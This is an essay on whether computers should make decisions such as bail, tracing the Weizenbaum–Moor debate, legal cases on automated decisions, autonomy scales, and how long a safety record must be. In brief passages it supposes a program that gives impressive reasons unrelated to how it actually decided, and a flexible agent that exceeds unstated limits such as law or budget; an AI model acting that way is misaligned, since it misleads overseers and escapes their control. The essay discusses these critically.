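# Should a track record decide which decisions computers may make?

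## What does it mean to let a computer decide?

Automated decision-making is the use of a computer to make, or help make, a decision that a person would otherwise have to make. Tax offices, benefit agencies, share-trading firms and makers of heart implants all use it. Since the 1970s, philosophers and computer scientists have argued over how far it should go, and in particular over whether people should keep making some decisions even if a computer would decide better.

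Bail is a useful test case for the arguments. After an arrest, a judge has to decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. A defendant who goes home may commit a crime or fail to come back to court, while one who stays in jail may lose a job or a home and may turn out to be innocent. The judge has to predict what the defendant will do from the information in a file. Suppose a computer program could make better predictions from the same file (researchers have tested something close to this on real bail records). Suppose also that if the program made the decisions, fewer people would be jailed without any increase in crime. Should the court let the program decide?

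On the comparative view, a decision may go to a computer whenever that gives better results than leaving it to people. On the categorical view, some decisions, likely including whether to send a person to jail, must not go to a computer, however good its results are. People who hold opposite views can accept the same figures about the program and still disagree about what the court should do.

Someone can be cautious about computers without holding the categorical view. John Havens, who directed an ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, told the interviewer in Conn (2017), *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, that people need to stay involved until systems can show that leaving people out is beneficial more often than not. This is a comparative position, since a good enough record would meet his objection.

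### Two senses of "making a decision"

The philosopher James Moor, in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), distinguished two senses of "making a decision" to answer the objection that computers do not decide anything. In the narrow sense, it means selecting a course of action, with or without any thought beforehand, as someone does when picking a card during a card trick. In the broad sense, it also includes investigating and evaluating the possible courses of action, then selecting one on that basis. A judge who tossed a coin to decide each defendant's bail would be making decisions only in the narrow sense.

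Few people doubt that a computer can do what a coin can do, but some doubt that it can decide in the broad sense, often on the grounds that it only follows its program or only does sums. Moor answered with the example of a checkers (draughts) program written by the computer scientist Arthur Samuel. Samuel estimated that exploring every path through a game would involve about 10^40 choices of moves, which would take 10^21 centuries at three choices per billionth of a second. Since the program could not simply look up the right move, it looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it might reach with a polynomial, a weighted sum in which each term stood for a feature of the board. Over many games, some against itself, it adjusted the weights and swapped features in and out, improving from a poor player to one that beat a champion.

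The program followed instructions for how to search, score and learn, but the weights it used came from the games. It found the available moves, evaluated them and chose one, so it made a decision in the broad sense. Moor added that its use of arithmetic does not count against this, because a human player could use the same polynomial, only much more slowly.

A second objection is that deciding requires consciousness. Moor pointed to decisions that people make without noticing, such as what to eat, what to wear, and how to get through heavy traffic while thinking about something else. If a driver can decide to change lanes without any awareness of doing so, then awareness is not essential to deciding. But all of Moor's examples come from beings who are conscious some of the time, and someone could argue that only such beings can decide, even when their attention is elsewhere. For the question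 of delegation, though, it matters little whether we call a program's output a decision, because the output can send a defendant to jail either way.

In law, what counts as a decision can have larger consequences. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer owed about $1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest, and had asked the tax office to waive the interest. An officer entered some details into a template system, which produced and sent a letter that the officer never read. The letter offered to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, including interest, and the taxpayer borrowed from a bank and paid it. The tax office later said that the letter was a mistake and that most of the interest was still due.

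All three judges thought the letter naturally read as meaning that the payment would clear the debt. But two of them held that nobody had decided to waive anything, because a decision needed both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and some outward expression of it, and no officer had gone through that process. Justice Kerr dissented, warning that the expectation of a human mental process behind every decision was fast becoming "an artefact of the past". The High Court refused to hear a further appeal that October (The Tax Institute, 2018).

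The ruling supports the consciousness objection less than it first appears to. Neither the officer nor the template software had investigated or evaluated the taxpayer's request, so neither had made a decision in Moor's broad sense. And the majority were asking whether an official had exercised a legal power, not whether a machine can weigh up a case.

### Ability and power

Moor drew the same distinction in reply to a third objection, that people make the decisions and merely use computers to do it. Moor argued that this confuses the ability to make decisions with the power to make them. Many people may be able to make the decisions a US president makes, but only one person at a time has the power to make them, and that power comes from an election under the Constitution. Voters use a president to make decisions for them, and nobody concludes that the president doesn't make those decisions.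 By the same reasoning, people can use a computer to make decisions and the computer can still be what makes them.

Being good at a decision is separate from having the power to make it. A law student who predicted better than any judge which defendants would return to court still could not release them, while a judge with a very poor record can. Justice Kerr's example in the tax case was a dog catcher who issues a tax demand. The recipient could safely ignore the demand even if the amount were correct.

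Making a program better at bail decisions doesn't give it the power to make them. Someone who already holds that power has to hand it over, so delegation is a grant of authority. Moor writes that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control."

Some legislatures explicitly give computers the power to make decisions while keeping a person answerable for how they make them. Under Britain's *Social Security Act 1998*, an officer or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" may make a minister's decisions on a long list of benefits. Australian agencies need express authority from Parliament before a system can make a decision under a statute, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026). The provision has to set out which decisions it covers and name an official who bears ultimate responsibility, usually by treating the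 computer's decision as that official's own.

A government can have such a power without using it widely. The British provision dates from the late 1990s, yet in 2023 the benefits department's privacy notice referred to automated processing "in some decision making" and allowed that some decisions could be entirely automated (PublicTechnology, *DWP amends personal data guidance to reflect use of ‘automated processing’*, 2023).

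The power given to a computer can be narrow or very wide. Checking whether a name is on a list requires no judgement. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, objected to a much wider power in an Australian bill. As introduced, the bill would have let the head of the disability-support agency arrange for programs to exercise a discretion, make an evaluative judgement or form a "state of mind". They knew of no precedent for this in Australian law, although by 2024 Parliament had passed 46 provisions that let a computer decide something. The Australian Government's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) described the power more modestly, as covering "some administrative tasks" such as processing claims and payments.

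It is harder to limit what a computer may decide when its task is open-ended. The psychologist Joshua Greene, also speaking to Conn, had no objection to a walking robot choosing where to put its feet, because a person has knowingly left it that choice. But an employer who tells an assistant to fix a problem assumes, without saying so, that the assistant won't break the law or spend the firm's whole budget on it. Greene worried that a flexible machine would be given the instruction but not the assumptions, so a person who meant to delegate one thing would delegate much more.

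People who build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer) draw much the same distinction as Moor. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a much weaker one run unattended on a simple job.

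### Degrees of delegation

There are several arrangements between a judge deciding alone and a computer deciding alone, and engineers have long graded them. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment. Later scales derived from it include the levels of driving automation and the five levels that Feng and colleagues propose, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses to sort AI agents by risk. Four levels are enough for the argument about who should decide.

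At the lowest level, the computer advises and a person decides. Judges in several American states use risk scores this way for parole and sentencing. This is not strictly delegation, since the judge keeps the power to decide. But a computer's advice can influence a decision more than its advisory role suggests. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, notes that judges did not fully understand how one such score was calculated because the method was a trade secret. It also recounts how the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, after mistaking it for an attacking military aircraft. The crews of two nearby warships had identified the aircraft correctly, but their captains did not dispute the cruiser's identification because they assumed that its sophisticated Aegis system gave its crew information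 they lacked.

At the next level, the computer decides unless a person objects. A partly automated car steers and brakes while the driver watches, ready to take the wheel. In the bail court, the program's order would take effect at the end of the day unless the judge canceled it. The weak point is that the person may not keep watching. According to Havens, telling people to sit there because the system works 99% of the time is the most dangerous arrangement of all, since they stop paying attention and then struggle to catch up when something goes wrong.

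A computer may also make the decision itself, and a person may review it afterwards. Justice Kerr observed that several Australian departments already made decisions in bulk this way, and that people became involved only when someone sought a review. A review is less useful if the decision has already done harm that can't be undone. An agency can repay money it wrongly withheld, but a court that corrects a bail decision after a week cannot undo the week the defendant has spent in jail.

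At the highest degree of delegation, the computer decides and nobody can override it. An implanted defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) lists it with airbags among the devices that leave no time for anyone to intervene. In other cases, rules prevent an override. Brennan and colleagues describe a tool that Australian officials have used since July 2024 to assess older people for home-care funding, and whose result the officials must accept. The older person can still challenge the result, and there had been 834 requests for a review by March 2026. The degree of delegation can therefore depend on whose position one considers.

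It can also differ between paper and practice. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system that could push the plane's nose down. Pilots could switch it off, but the manual did not mention the system and nobody had trained them to override it, so the override was no use in flight to a pilot who didn't know about it. Shneiderman uses the case to warn against excessive automation.

Shneiderman objects more broadly that scales of this kind place human control and automation at opposite ends of one line, as if more of one always meant less of the other. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated and also gives the surgeon finer control of the incision. The objection is fair as far as design goes, but the four degrees measure only who has the last word. They don't measure who did the work leading up to it, and the two can differ sharply. A later refinement of the 1978 scale split automation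 into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, which is close to Moor's broad sense with one step added. In those terms, a judge who signs whatever the risk score suggests still chooses the action but has handed over nearly all of the analysis.

### Can it, may it, and will people accept it?

People tend to confuse three questions about the bail program. The first is whether it can decide well. Answering this requires evidence about what happens to defendants under the program and under judges. The second is whether letting it decide is permissible, which is a moral and legal question. The third is whether defendants, judges and the public will accept letting it decide. Surveys and experiments can answer the third question, but that answer doesn't settle the other two.

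The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gave Conn an example of how easily they merge. He said that people rely on machines more and more, and are "OK with them making such decisions" as long as the decisions are good. That may describe how people feel, but it doesn't show that they ought to feel that way, or that they can tell which decisions are good. The captains near the Vincennes accepted a wrong judgement, and a defendant might just as easily reject a program that is right more often than the judge.

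Holders of the comparative and categorical views disagree about how the first question bears on the second. The former think evidence of better results is enough to make delegation permissible, while the latter think that for some decisions no such evidence could be enough. Moor disagreed on this point with Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist he set out to answer, who wanted to keep computers from serving as judges at all.

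The comparative view treats acceptance as one of the results by which to judge a program. If defendants trust the program so little that they stop coming to court, its results are worse than its predictions suggested, and that counts against using it. On the categorical view, a court could be wrong to let the program send a defendant to jail even if every defendant in the city consented.

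## What did Weizenbaum and Moor argue in the 1970s?

In 1966, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Joseph Weizenbaum released ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's remarks into questions. If someone typed that they were unhappy, it asked why. Weizenbaum considered it a gimmick. But his secretary, who had seen him create it, asked him to leave the room so she could use it in private, and some of his colleagues predicted cheap automated therapy for everyone. According to The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.*, reactions like these made him an early sceptic of artificial intelligence.

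Ten years later he published *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He was concerned with how a computer would learn about the world. People learn about it by growing up in it as human beings, and a computer would have to learn some other way. He therefore argued that a computer's intelligence, however great, would stay "alien" to ours over a certain range of human affairs. At least one early reviewer took the book to predict that computers will never be clever enough to serve as judges or psychiatrists. Weizenbaum (1976) objected in *A Response to John McCarthy* that he had set no limit on the intelligence a computer could attain, and that he had warned against inferring from present ignorance that computers will never manage something.

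On Weizenbaum's view, a program in the bail court could estimate better than any judge how often defendants with a given history fail to return. But it would never have felt ashamed in front of family or afraid of a jail cell, and on his view it could not learn from a file what those feelings are like.

Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of the decisions might be "correct" (the quotation marks are his). But he argued that they would still rest "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He called it a monstrous obscenity even to ask what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer. His objection is fully categorical, and a better track record does not answer it, because he rejected even correct decisions.

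The same page of the book has a milder sentence, which Berry (2024) quotes alongside the stronger one in *Judging Computation*. Since we do not now have any way of making computers wise, Weizenbaum wrote, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom." The repeated "now" seems to allow for a wise computer later, while "always and necessarily" in the stronger sentence rules one out. In a draft review, McCarthy (1976) accused Weizenbaum of making extreme statements and later contradicting them. Sarasin (2022), rereading the whole book more than forty years on, also found it sweeping and contradictory. The two sentences are compatible only if computers can never become wise about human affairs, so Weizenbaum's argument depends heavily on whether their alienness is permanent and why it should matter.

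### Buchanan's reconstruction

Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried to turn the book into an argument that people could check. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, admitted to misgivings about squeezing 280 pages into a few lines, and came up with roughly this:

- It is wrong for us to cause anyone to treat people as less than "whole persons".
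- Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore the parts of human experience that no language can describe.
- Therefore it is wrong for us to have computers deal with human affairs, meaning tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow without a further assumption, that a decision maker who doesn't fully understand someone's problem thereby treats that person as less than whole. Buchanan came close to stating this assumption when he added that computers lack a person's complete view of other people. But it would also condemn some ordinary human decisions. A bail judge working from a file doesn't fully understand the defendant either, and few people would say that the judge therefore wrongs the defendant.

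Buchanan's own doubts were mostly about the moral premise. He pointed out that it is sometimes desirable to treat people as anonymous, as in voting. An official who counts ballots ignores everything about the voters except their marks on the paper, and the voters are better off for it. So the premise can't hold for every dealing between people and institutions, and anyone who uses it against a computer judge has to explain why judging is unlike counting votes. There may well be a good explanation, but Buchanan complained that Weizenbaum had largely left it "as an exercise for the reader".

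Buchanan also noted that, taken to its extreme, the view implies that even the worst human decision makers are better qualified than the best program anyone could write. He found it more credible that programs are dangerous in the hands of poor managers. A competent manager, on his account, understands the basis for a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them. A program is also less dangerous in anyone's hands if it can show its reasoning from problem to solution and answer questions about its assumptions. He conceded that programs of the time were hard to understand, and that managers of many sorts had handed over some of their responsibility to technology.

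Weizenbaum's attitude to giving reasons distressed Buchanan most. Weizenbaum had wondered why scientists who wanted to halt genetic research felt they had to explain themselves. Buchanan replied that the public and its representatives cannot make informed decisions if scientists won't give reasons. He also found little comfort in Weizenbaum's appeal to the "inner voice" that tells a person an act is wrong. Nobody else can hear that voice, so knowing that a scientist has consulted it does not necessarily make us safer.

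Weizenbaum never published an answer to this review. He wrote to Buchanan in September 1976 that it was so deep that he would want to reply only after considerable thought, and that he would not find the time. He instead answered John McCarthy, whose review had made him angry.

### Is an alien intelligence a worse judge?

McCarthy worked at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, and his exchange with Weizenbaum in the spring of 1976 was bad-tempered on both sides. He understood the point about alienness, but in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (McCarthy, 1976) he offered the counterexample of people who are deaf and blind, whose experience differs enormously from other people's yet who arrive at surprisingly similar views of the world.

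McCarthy's example is too weak to refute Weizenbaum's claim that a mind can't reach an ordinary view of the world without living a human life. Someone who is deaf and blind still has a human body and a human childhood, usually with people who love them, so the example shows only that a mind can reach that view without sight or hearing.

Ten years later, McCarthy (1986) gave a better answer in *Reply to Weizenbaum*. He suggested that a program might learn by scientific experiment how people work and come to know more about them than they know themselves, just as people know more about dogs and apes than dogs and apes do. But he called this "just an opinion" and did not think the problem was ripe for anyone to attack. He regarded Weizenbaum's "never" as an opinion too, and compared the dispute to arguing about whether humanity will eventually travel to other galaxies.

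Other readers accepted that the gulf would exist but disagreed about what followed from it. Kuipers (1976), in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, written at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, expected an "enormous cultural gulf" between people and any intelligent computer. He said social scientists can tell us a good deal about how much culture a psychiatrist needs to share with a patient, or a judge with the people in court. A computer might well share too little, but that would make it unsuitable "as a technical judgment, rather than as a moral judgment." Evidence can overturn a technical judgement. If a computer turned out to do the job well despite the gulf, Kuipers would no longer have a reason to keep it out of court, though Weizenbaum still would.

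The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976) dismissed most of the arguments in Weizenbaum's book about the limits of computers as repeated assertions of faith, but he found one "persuasive kernel", which was that compassion and judgement draw on a knowledge of the world that takes a lifetime of being human to acquire, or, as he put it, of having shared love. He thought it unlikely, and undesirable, that machines would get that experience, so many realms would remain uniquely human. He also wrote that people should not trust a complex program merely because they think they designed it intelligently. They should regard it as one more experiment, "to be validated only by experience." For some tasks, then, he wanted a track record before anyone trusted a machine, but for moral decisions he wanted people to keep the responsibility whatever the machine's record.

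### What machine therapy would do to patients

Part of the quarrel between Weizenbaum and McCarthy was about whether machines should practise psychotherapy. Both men thought that people sometimes should, and McCarthy saw no objection to a machine doing it if the machine cured people.

Weizenbaum answered with the example of prefrontal lobotomy, an operation on the brain that "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what harm it does to the patient and the surgeon. He thought that many surgeons, after years of seeing patients mainly as objects to cut and sew, come to see them only as objects, and eventually see everyone that way, including themselves. He accepted that surgeons need some psychological distance to cut into living flesh, but thought they should still inwardly see the patient as a whole person. He thought it even more important that nobody lead a patient into a situation that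 forces or even encourages the patient to see himself as a mere object. Weizenbaum feared that therapy by computer "necessarily induces just this kind of self-image". He also expected the practice to spread an image of what it means to be human that would be ruinous for human culture.

Here Weizenbaum was concerned with what happens to a person who has to take their troubles to a machine, which could happen even if the machine understood them perfectly. The earlier argument, about alien bases, concerned what a computer lacks. This one fits less neatly into the categorical view, because harm to the person is a kind of result, and someone who holds the comparative view can count it.

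McCarthy saw this at once. In a reply dated two days after Weizenbaum's message, he preferred to say that lobotomy doesn't cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. By that definition, a program that left its patients thinking of themselves as objects would not have cured them either, and the results of a proper trial would be evidence against it. McCarthy had no such program to recommend, and he thought it was too early to work on a computer therapist until people understood mental processes better. But he asked whether it would be immoral to try, "assuming the precautions customary in medicine for testing efficacy and side-effects". He also asked for a definition of obscenity, so that a graduate student in artificial intelligence could be sure of not committing one.

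By this stage Weizenbaum and Moor agreed on more than their tone suggests. Neither thought that patients were cured just because their symptoms had disappeared. They disagreed about whether anyone needed to run the trial. Weizenbaum wrote "necessarily", but he also called the effect his fear and his belief, allowed that others might disagree, and cited no patients. His best-known observation doesn't support his claim especially well either. A secretary who wants to be alone with a program seems to have mistaken it for a confidant, which is quite different from seeing herself as a thing. Much more recently, as The New Republic recounts, OpenAI's head of safety wrote of feeling "heard & warm" after talking to ChatGPT about stress. Weizenbaum could reply that this is exactly the illusion he objected to, since nobody was listening. That would be a serious objection, but it concerns a false belief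 about the machine, and he would still need evidence about what patients come to believe about themselves.

### Moor's three empirical claims

When Moor took up the question in 1979, he began by separating what computers can do from what we should let them do. He set aside the possibility that a computer might be a person, because he thought that interesting results about decisions would follow without raising matters of civil rights. He also set aside the mathematical limits on computing. Logicians had proved that no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. But this seems to limit people just as much, and if someone seriously set out to sort complicated programs into those that stop and those that don't, a computer would probably make fewer mistakes. For Moor the interesting comparison was always with people, and he made three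 claims about it:

1. How able a computer is at a given intellectual activity is essentially an empirical matter.
2. It is possible to gather evidence that settles how able it is.
3. For most kinds of intellectual activity, nobody yet knows whether computers will one day match or exceed people.

Moor regarded this as common sense, which he found somewhat lacking in discussions of the subject. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, announced that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in the visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. In 1972 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus concluded that further significant progress was extremely unlikely, partly because so much had failed and partly because people grasp a situation as a whole, without consciously analysing it. Moor thought both verdicts premature.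 Anyone could use early failures to dismiss any young science, and our being unaware of a process doesn't show that a computer couldn't carry it out.

His example was DENDRAL, a program that Buchanan and Lederberg had helped to develop. It chose among scientific hypotheses, a task that seems impossible to program. For certain families of molecules, it could work out which structure best explained the readings from a mass spectrometer, and its work was expert even compared with the best human performance. In most other areas of chemistry it did no better than a novice, and sometimes worse. Someone who had seen only its good results might have trusted it with problems it could not handle.

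The physicist Daniel Greenberger had complained two years earlier that the picture of people as computers could not be refuted. In *Book-review complaint*, a letter defending Weizenbaum, Greenberger (1977) said that researchers began by denying that people have any qualities a computer cannot model, then dismissed every apparent exception. Moor's claims don't have this fault, because they concern performance on particular tasks, and a computer can fail a task. His third claim described the evidence available in 1979, so it could become outdated without weakening the other two.

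### Clear standards, fuzzy standards and MYCIN

Moor named two features of a decision maker's performance that could count as empirical evidence of its ability: its record of decisions and the justifications it offers for them. How much weight each deserves depends on the kind of decision.

Picking a horse to win a race is a decision under clear standards, because the horse either wins or it doesn't. After enough bets, preferably in a variety of races, the bettor has a record that anyone can read. A bettor with a good record hardly needs to explain the choices, and explanations do little to make up for a bad record. They become important only when there is no record or someone has reason to distrust it.

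Grading essays is a decision under fuzzy standards. It may be impossible to count how many "correct" grades a professor has given, but a colleague can still ask why an essay got a B and judge the answer. The fuzzier the standards, the harder it is to build a clear record and the more the justifications matter. Many decisions, such as bail, fall somewhere between clear and fuzzy standards. It is clear whether a released defendant came back to court, but not whether the risk of release was worth taking.

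Samuel's checkers program, which Moor had already used to show that computers make decisions, can be judged by a clear standard. Even if nobody can mark a single move right or wrong, a series of moves ends in a win or it doesn't. Moor was impressed that the program had beaten a champion, but he thought it would need a substantial record against a variety of opponents to establish its competence.

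His example for fuzzy standards was MYCIN, a program that advised hospital doctors on treating bacterial infections. Doctors often had to start treatment before the laboratory had identified the bacteria, and many were not specialists in such infections. MYCIN first asked for the facts of the case, including any test results, and concluded which organisms were probably involved. It then asked about such things as allergies, the state of the kidneys and liver, and the site of the infection, and recommended a therapy. It used more than 200 rules, each stating what to conclude or do if certain conditions held. Because the rules were explicit, it could explain why it wanted a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion. The doctor could therefore check its competence on the current case without knowing how it had done on others.

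In a preliminary evaluation, experts found MYCIN's recommended therapies acceptable in 75% of cases. Moor gave this as an example of how people can assess a computer even when experts disagree about the right answer. It does show that, but it is weak evidence for letting MYCIN decide, because the figure measures agreement with experts, not how many patients recovered. Moor also didn't say how often the same experts would have accepted recommendations from an ordinary hospital doctor or from one another. A rate of 75% would be poor if they accepted each other's recommendations 95% of the time, but impressive if they accepted only 60%.

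Moor thought evidence about a program's inner workings was also useful in practice, since a program that usually performs well may contain hidden bugs. He didn't think it essential in principle, because we routinely judge other people competent without knowing how their brains work. Here he differed from Buchanan, who held that a competent manager had to understand the basis for a program's decisions before relying on them.

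### Lack of information or lack of competence?

Weizenbaum claimed that computers are outsiders to human affairs, much as people can be outsiders to other cultures, and that an outsider's reasons must be inappropriate to the setting. Moor replied that Weizenbaum had confused lack of information with lack of competence. There may be good reasons not to give outsiders the power to make some decisions, but an informed outsider can be perfectly competent. A visiting physician may make better medical decisions than anyone in the community. A computer never gets bacterial infections, but it may be very good at deciding how to treat them.

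Moor also argued that Weizenbaum's word "bases" could mean two things. If Weizenbaum meant the computer's internal workings, then a difference from human workings is not in itself a defect. Whether they differ at all depends on how they are described. Samuel's program was like a human player in looking a few moves ahead, but unlike one in scoring positions with a polynomial. And a computer that outperformed people would very probably be doing something they don't. If Weizenbaum meant the justifications a computer could offer, then he had not shown that they must be bad. Moor wrote that a computer judge could conceivably give outstanding ones, from detailed legal precedents to "a superb philosophical theory of justice". He added that this may never happen. His point was only that Weizenbaum had not proved his claim that it never could.

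I think Moor's reply succeeds against the words "always and necessarily", but it is less clear that it answers the argument from alienness. Moor's informed outsider must be able to get the missing information, and Lederberg argued that nobody can supply it because it comes only from having lived as a human being. The visiting physician has that experience and a computer does not. This difference doesn't matter for decisions about infections, but it might for deciding how much mercy to show a frightened nineteen-year-old.

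Moor could answer that if the missing experience matters, it should lead to worse decisions or worse justifications, which people can find. If it does neither, Weizenbaum needs to explain why anyone should care about it. This seems to me Moor's strongest reply, although it relies on the justifications reflecting how the program reached its decisions. MYCIN's explanations came from the same rules that produced its advice. But someone could build a program that reached its decisions one way and then composed impressive reasons for them another way, and a reader who judged it by those reasons would learn little about how it would treat the next defendant.

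The same demand for evidence applies to people who trust computers too readily. Moor argued that "the computer says so" should carry no weight unless someone has rigorously tested the computer's competence at that specific task. He imagined a company spokesman announcing that a computer had decided on a 20% layoff, when managers had made the hard decision and the computer had only worked out which fifth of the employees had the least seniority. He thought that even people who use a computer directly can accept its output too uncritically, and he found this especially worrying at a time when computers had a part in decisions about whether to launch nuclear missiles.

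### Three dubious maxims

Even if a computer can make a decision competently, we still have to decide whether to let it. Moor considered three rules for deciding this that sound sensible, and argued that each one fails.

One rule is that computers should never make decisions that people want to make for themselves. The rule has some merit. A computer could competently decide which shoe you should put on first in the morning, but that would be a meaningless intrusion and make your life worse. But people might also want to keep making medical decisions that a computer could make far better. If letting the computer decide would save many lives and prevent a great deal of suffering, Moor thought there was a powerful moral argument for it, even if doctors would enjoy making those decisions themselves.

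Moor gave counterexamples to a rule that sounds even more reasonable, that computers should never make decisions that people can make more competently. The rule is appealing because nobody wants the worse decision maker in charge of a life-or-death choice. But Moor argued that some kinds of factory work and prolonged space travel can be so boring, time-consuming or dangerous that it would be better to accept somewhat worse decisions from a computer than to make people endure these conditions.

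Moor thought the third rule, that computers should never make decisions people cannot override, was the most plausible. He challenged it with a hypothetical case about cars. When people drive, tens of thousands die in accidents and hundreds of thousands are injured. If computers drove much more safely, and the accident rate soared whenever passengers overrode them, there would be a persuasive argument for removing the override. Here Moor again departed from Buchanan, for whom a competent manager always kept an override. Because the rule is absolute, Moor needed only one possible case to defeat it. He did not claim that overrides usually make things worse, and his example gives no reason to think so.

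### Competence first, then consequences

Moor's shoe and factory examples show that he did not think the better decision maker should always decide. Even if a computer chose shoes perfectly, it might still be wrong to let it choose them, and a computer may be the right choice to run a production line even if it does so slightly worse than a person. Moor recommended regarding computer decision making "instrumentally", which meant using it where it better promotes our values and goals. So we have to ask whether the computer is competent and how anyone has shown it, and also why, given what we care about, it should make this decision in this situation instead of a person. The only decision he ruled out for computers altogether was the choice of those basic goals and values.

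On Moor's view, a court deciding bail would have to do more than compare the program's predictions with the judges'. Better predictions would establish the program's competence, but the court would still have to ask what else would change if it adopted the program, for example whether judges would lose the habit of thinking about who should be in jail. If the effects were bad enough, then by Moor's own reasoning the court should keep its judges, even though they predict less well.

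Moor assumed that a computer is causally responsible for its decisions but not legally or morally responsible. "One cannot sue a computer," he wrote. He concluded that people have a continuing responsibility to raise both questions whenever a computer is making decisions, and he expected strong pressures, including economic ones, to discourage them from doing so. If people stopped asking, he saw a danger of dehumanization, with either computers or people making decisions that the other should make.

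This duty conflicts somewhat with the car that has no override. Someone who can't countermand a computer may have trouble fulfilling a responsibility for what it does. Moor would presumably say that the public can still take the cars off the road even if a passenger can't grab the wheel. That seems right, but to use that power the public needs to be able to notice that something is wrong and to have a working alternative, which would be hard to provide in a city with no human drivers left.

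### Does this answer Weizenbaum?

Moor's paper replied to Weizenbaum's claim about the bases of computers' decisions, but it didn't discuss the patient who comes to see himself as an object. Moor did discuss dehumanization, which he attributed to people failing to ask the right questions. Weizenbaum, however, worried about what the practice might do to patients even if a careful committee had approved it.

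Moor's approach can take the worry into account. He counted the intrusion against the shoe program because of what it would do to the person's life, and damage to patients' self-image is a harm of the same kind. If therapy by computer caused such damage, that would count against the practice, and enough damage would be decisive. Moor and McCarthy agree on this, and Weizenbaum's own terms, "price" and "cost", also allow for this kind of weighing. A clinic could test for the damage by giving some patients a human therapist and others a program, then asking them a year later how they think of themselves.

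But such a trial could miss much of what Weizenbaum feared. He expected a change in a whole culture's idea of what people are, which may not show up as a difference between two groups of patients in the same culture. The harm could also build up through many separate decisions, each of which looked beneficial at the time.

Moor wanted people to judge computers by basic human goals and values, which he took to be fairly constant. Weizenbaum thought that tools help to form the people who use them, and wrote that they "instruct man about his own identity." If he was right, a society that relied on computers for therapy and justice might gradually come to expect less from both. It could then examine the computers' record, ask Moor's two questions in good faith, and be satisfied because its idea of a good result had changed. Moor argued that computers should not decide what our values should be,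 but he said nothing about computers changing our values without deciding anything. Weizenbaum did not show that such a change would happen, and it may not, but a society that had already changed in this way would have trouble recognizing it.

Weizenbaum sometimes objected to how people are treated, whatever the effects. When McCarthy objected to his sentence that an individual "is dehumanized whenever he is treated as less than a whole person", Weizenbaum replied that it was a statement of fact. On this reading, the treatment itself is wrong, even if every patient gets better and none of them feels like an object. Moor could accommodate this only by counting respect for the whole person among our basic goals. He could add it, because he offered human life and happiness, the reduction of suffering, and the search for truth and understanding as examples of such goals. A court that shared this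 goal could then accept everything in the bail program's record and still refuse to use the program.

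## What would a track record have to show?

Moor wanted a substantial record before anyone declared Samuel's checkers program competent, but he didn't say how long that record would have to be. For decisions with clear standards, we can estimate the length roughly using statistics. When the errors that matter are rare disasters, the record would have to be discouragingly long.

### How many cases are enough?

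Suppose a program makes a disastrous mistake in a fraction p of its cases, and that the cases are independent, so a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in the next any more likely. The chance that it gets through one case safely is 1 − p, and the chance for n cases is (1 − p)^n. If p were 1%, the program would get through 300 cases safely only about 4.9% of the time. So if it has had 300 cases without a disaster, a failure rate of 1% or more would be surprising.

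The same reasoning works for any number of cases. Statisticians often ask for 95% confidence, which here means ruling out every failure rate that would produce n independent trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. The highest rate not ruled out, p, satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3. After n trials without a failure, then, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

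This is only an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. A program that never fails and one that fails once in 10,000 cases will usually have the same record after 300.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Crashes on American roads had killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which is how far the cars would have to drive without killing anyone to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If the cars killed one person along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. (The company Waymo had reached 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025.)

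It takes much longer to show that the cars are safer than people. If they killed 20% fewer people per mile, they would need to drive about 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing it, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. If they killed only 5% fewer, an 80% chance would take 215 billion miles, because a small advantage is hard to tell apart from luck. Less serious harms are easier to study because they are more common. Under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries. A company could therefore have good evidence about injuries many years before it had good evidence about deaths.

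A track record also has to show how many cases went well. American companies must report crashes involving their self-driving cars but not how many miles the cars drive, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an article from IIHS, an insurers' safety institute. Ten crashes could be a good record or a terrible one, depending on the mileage.

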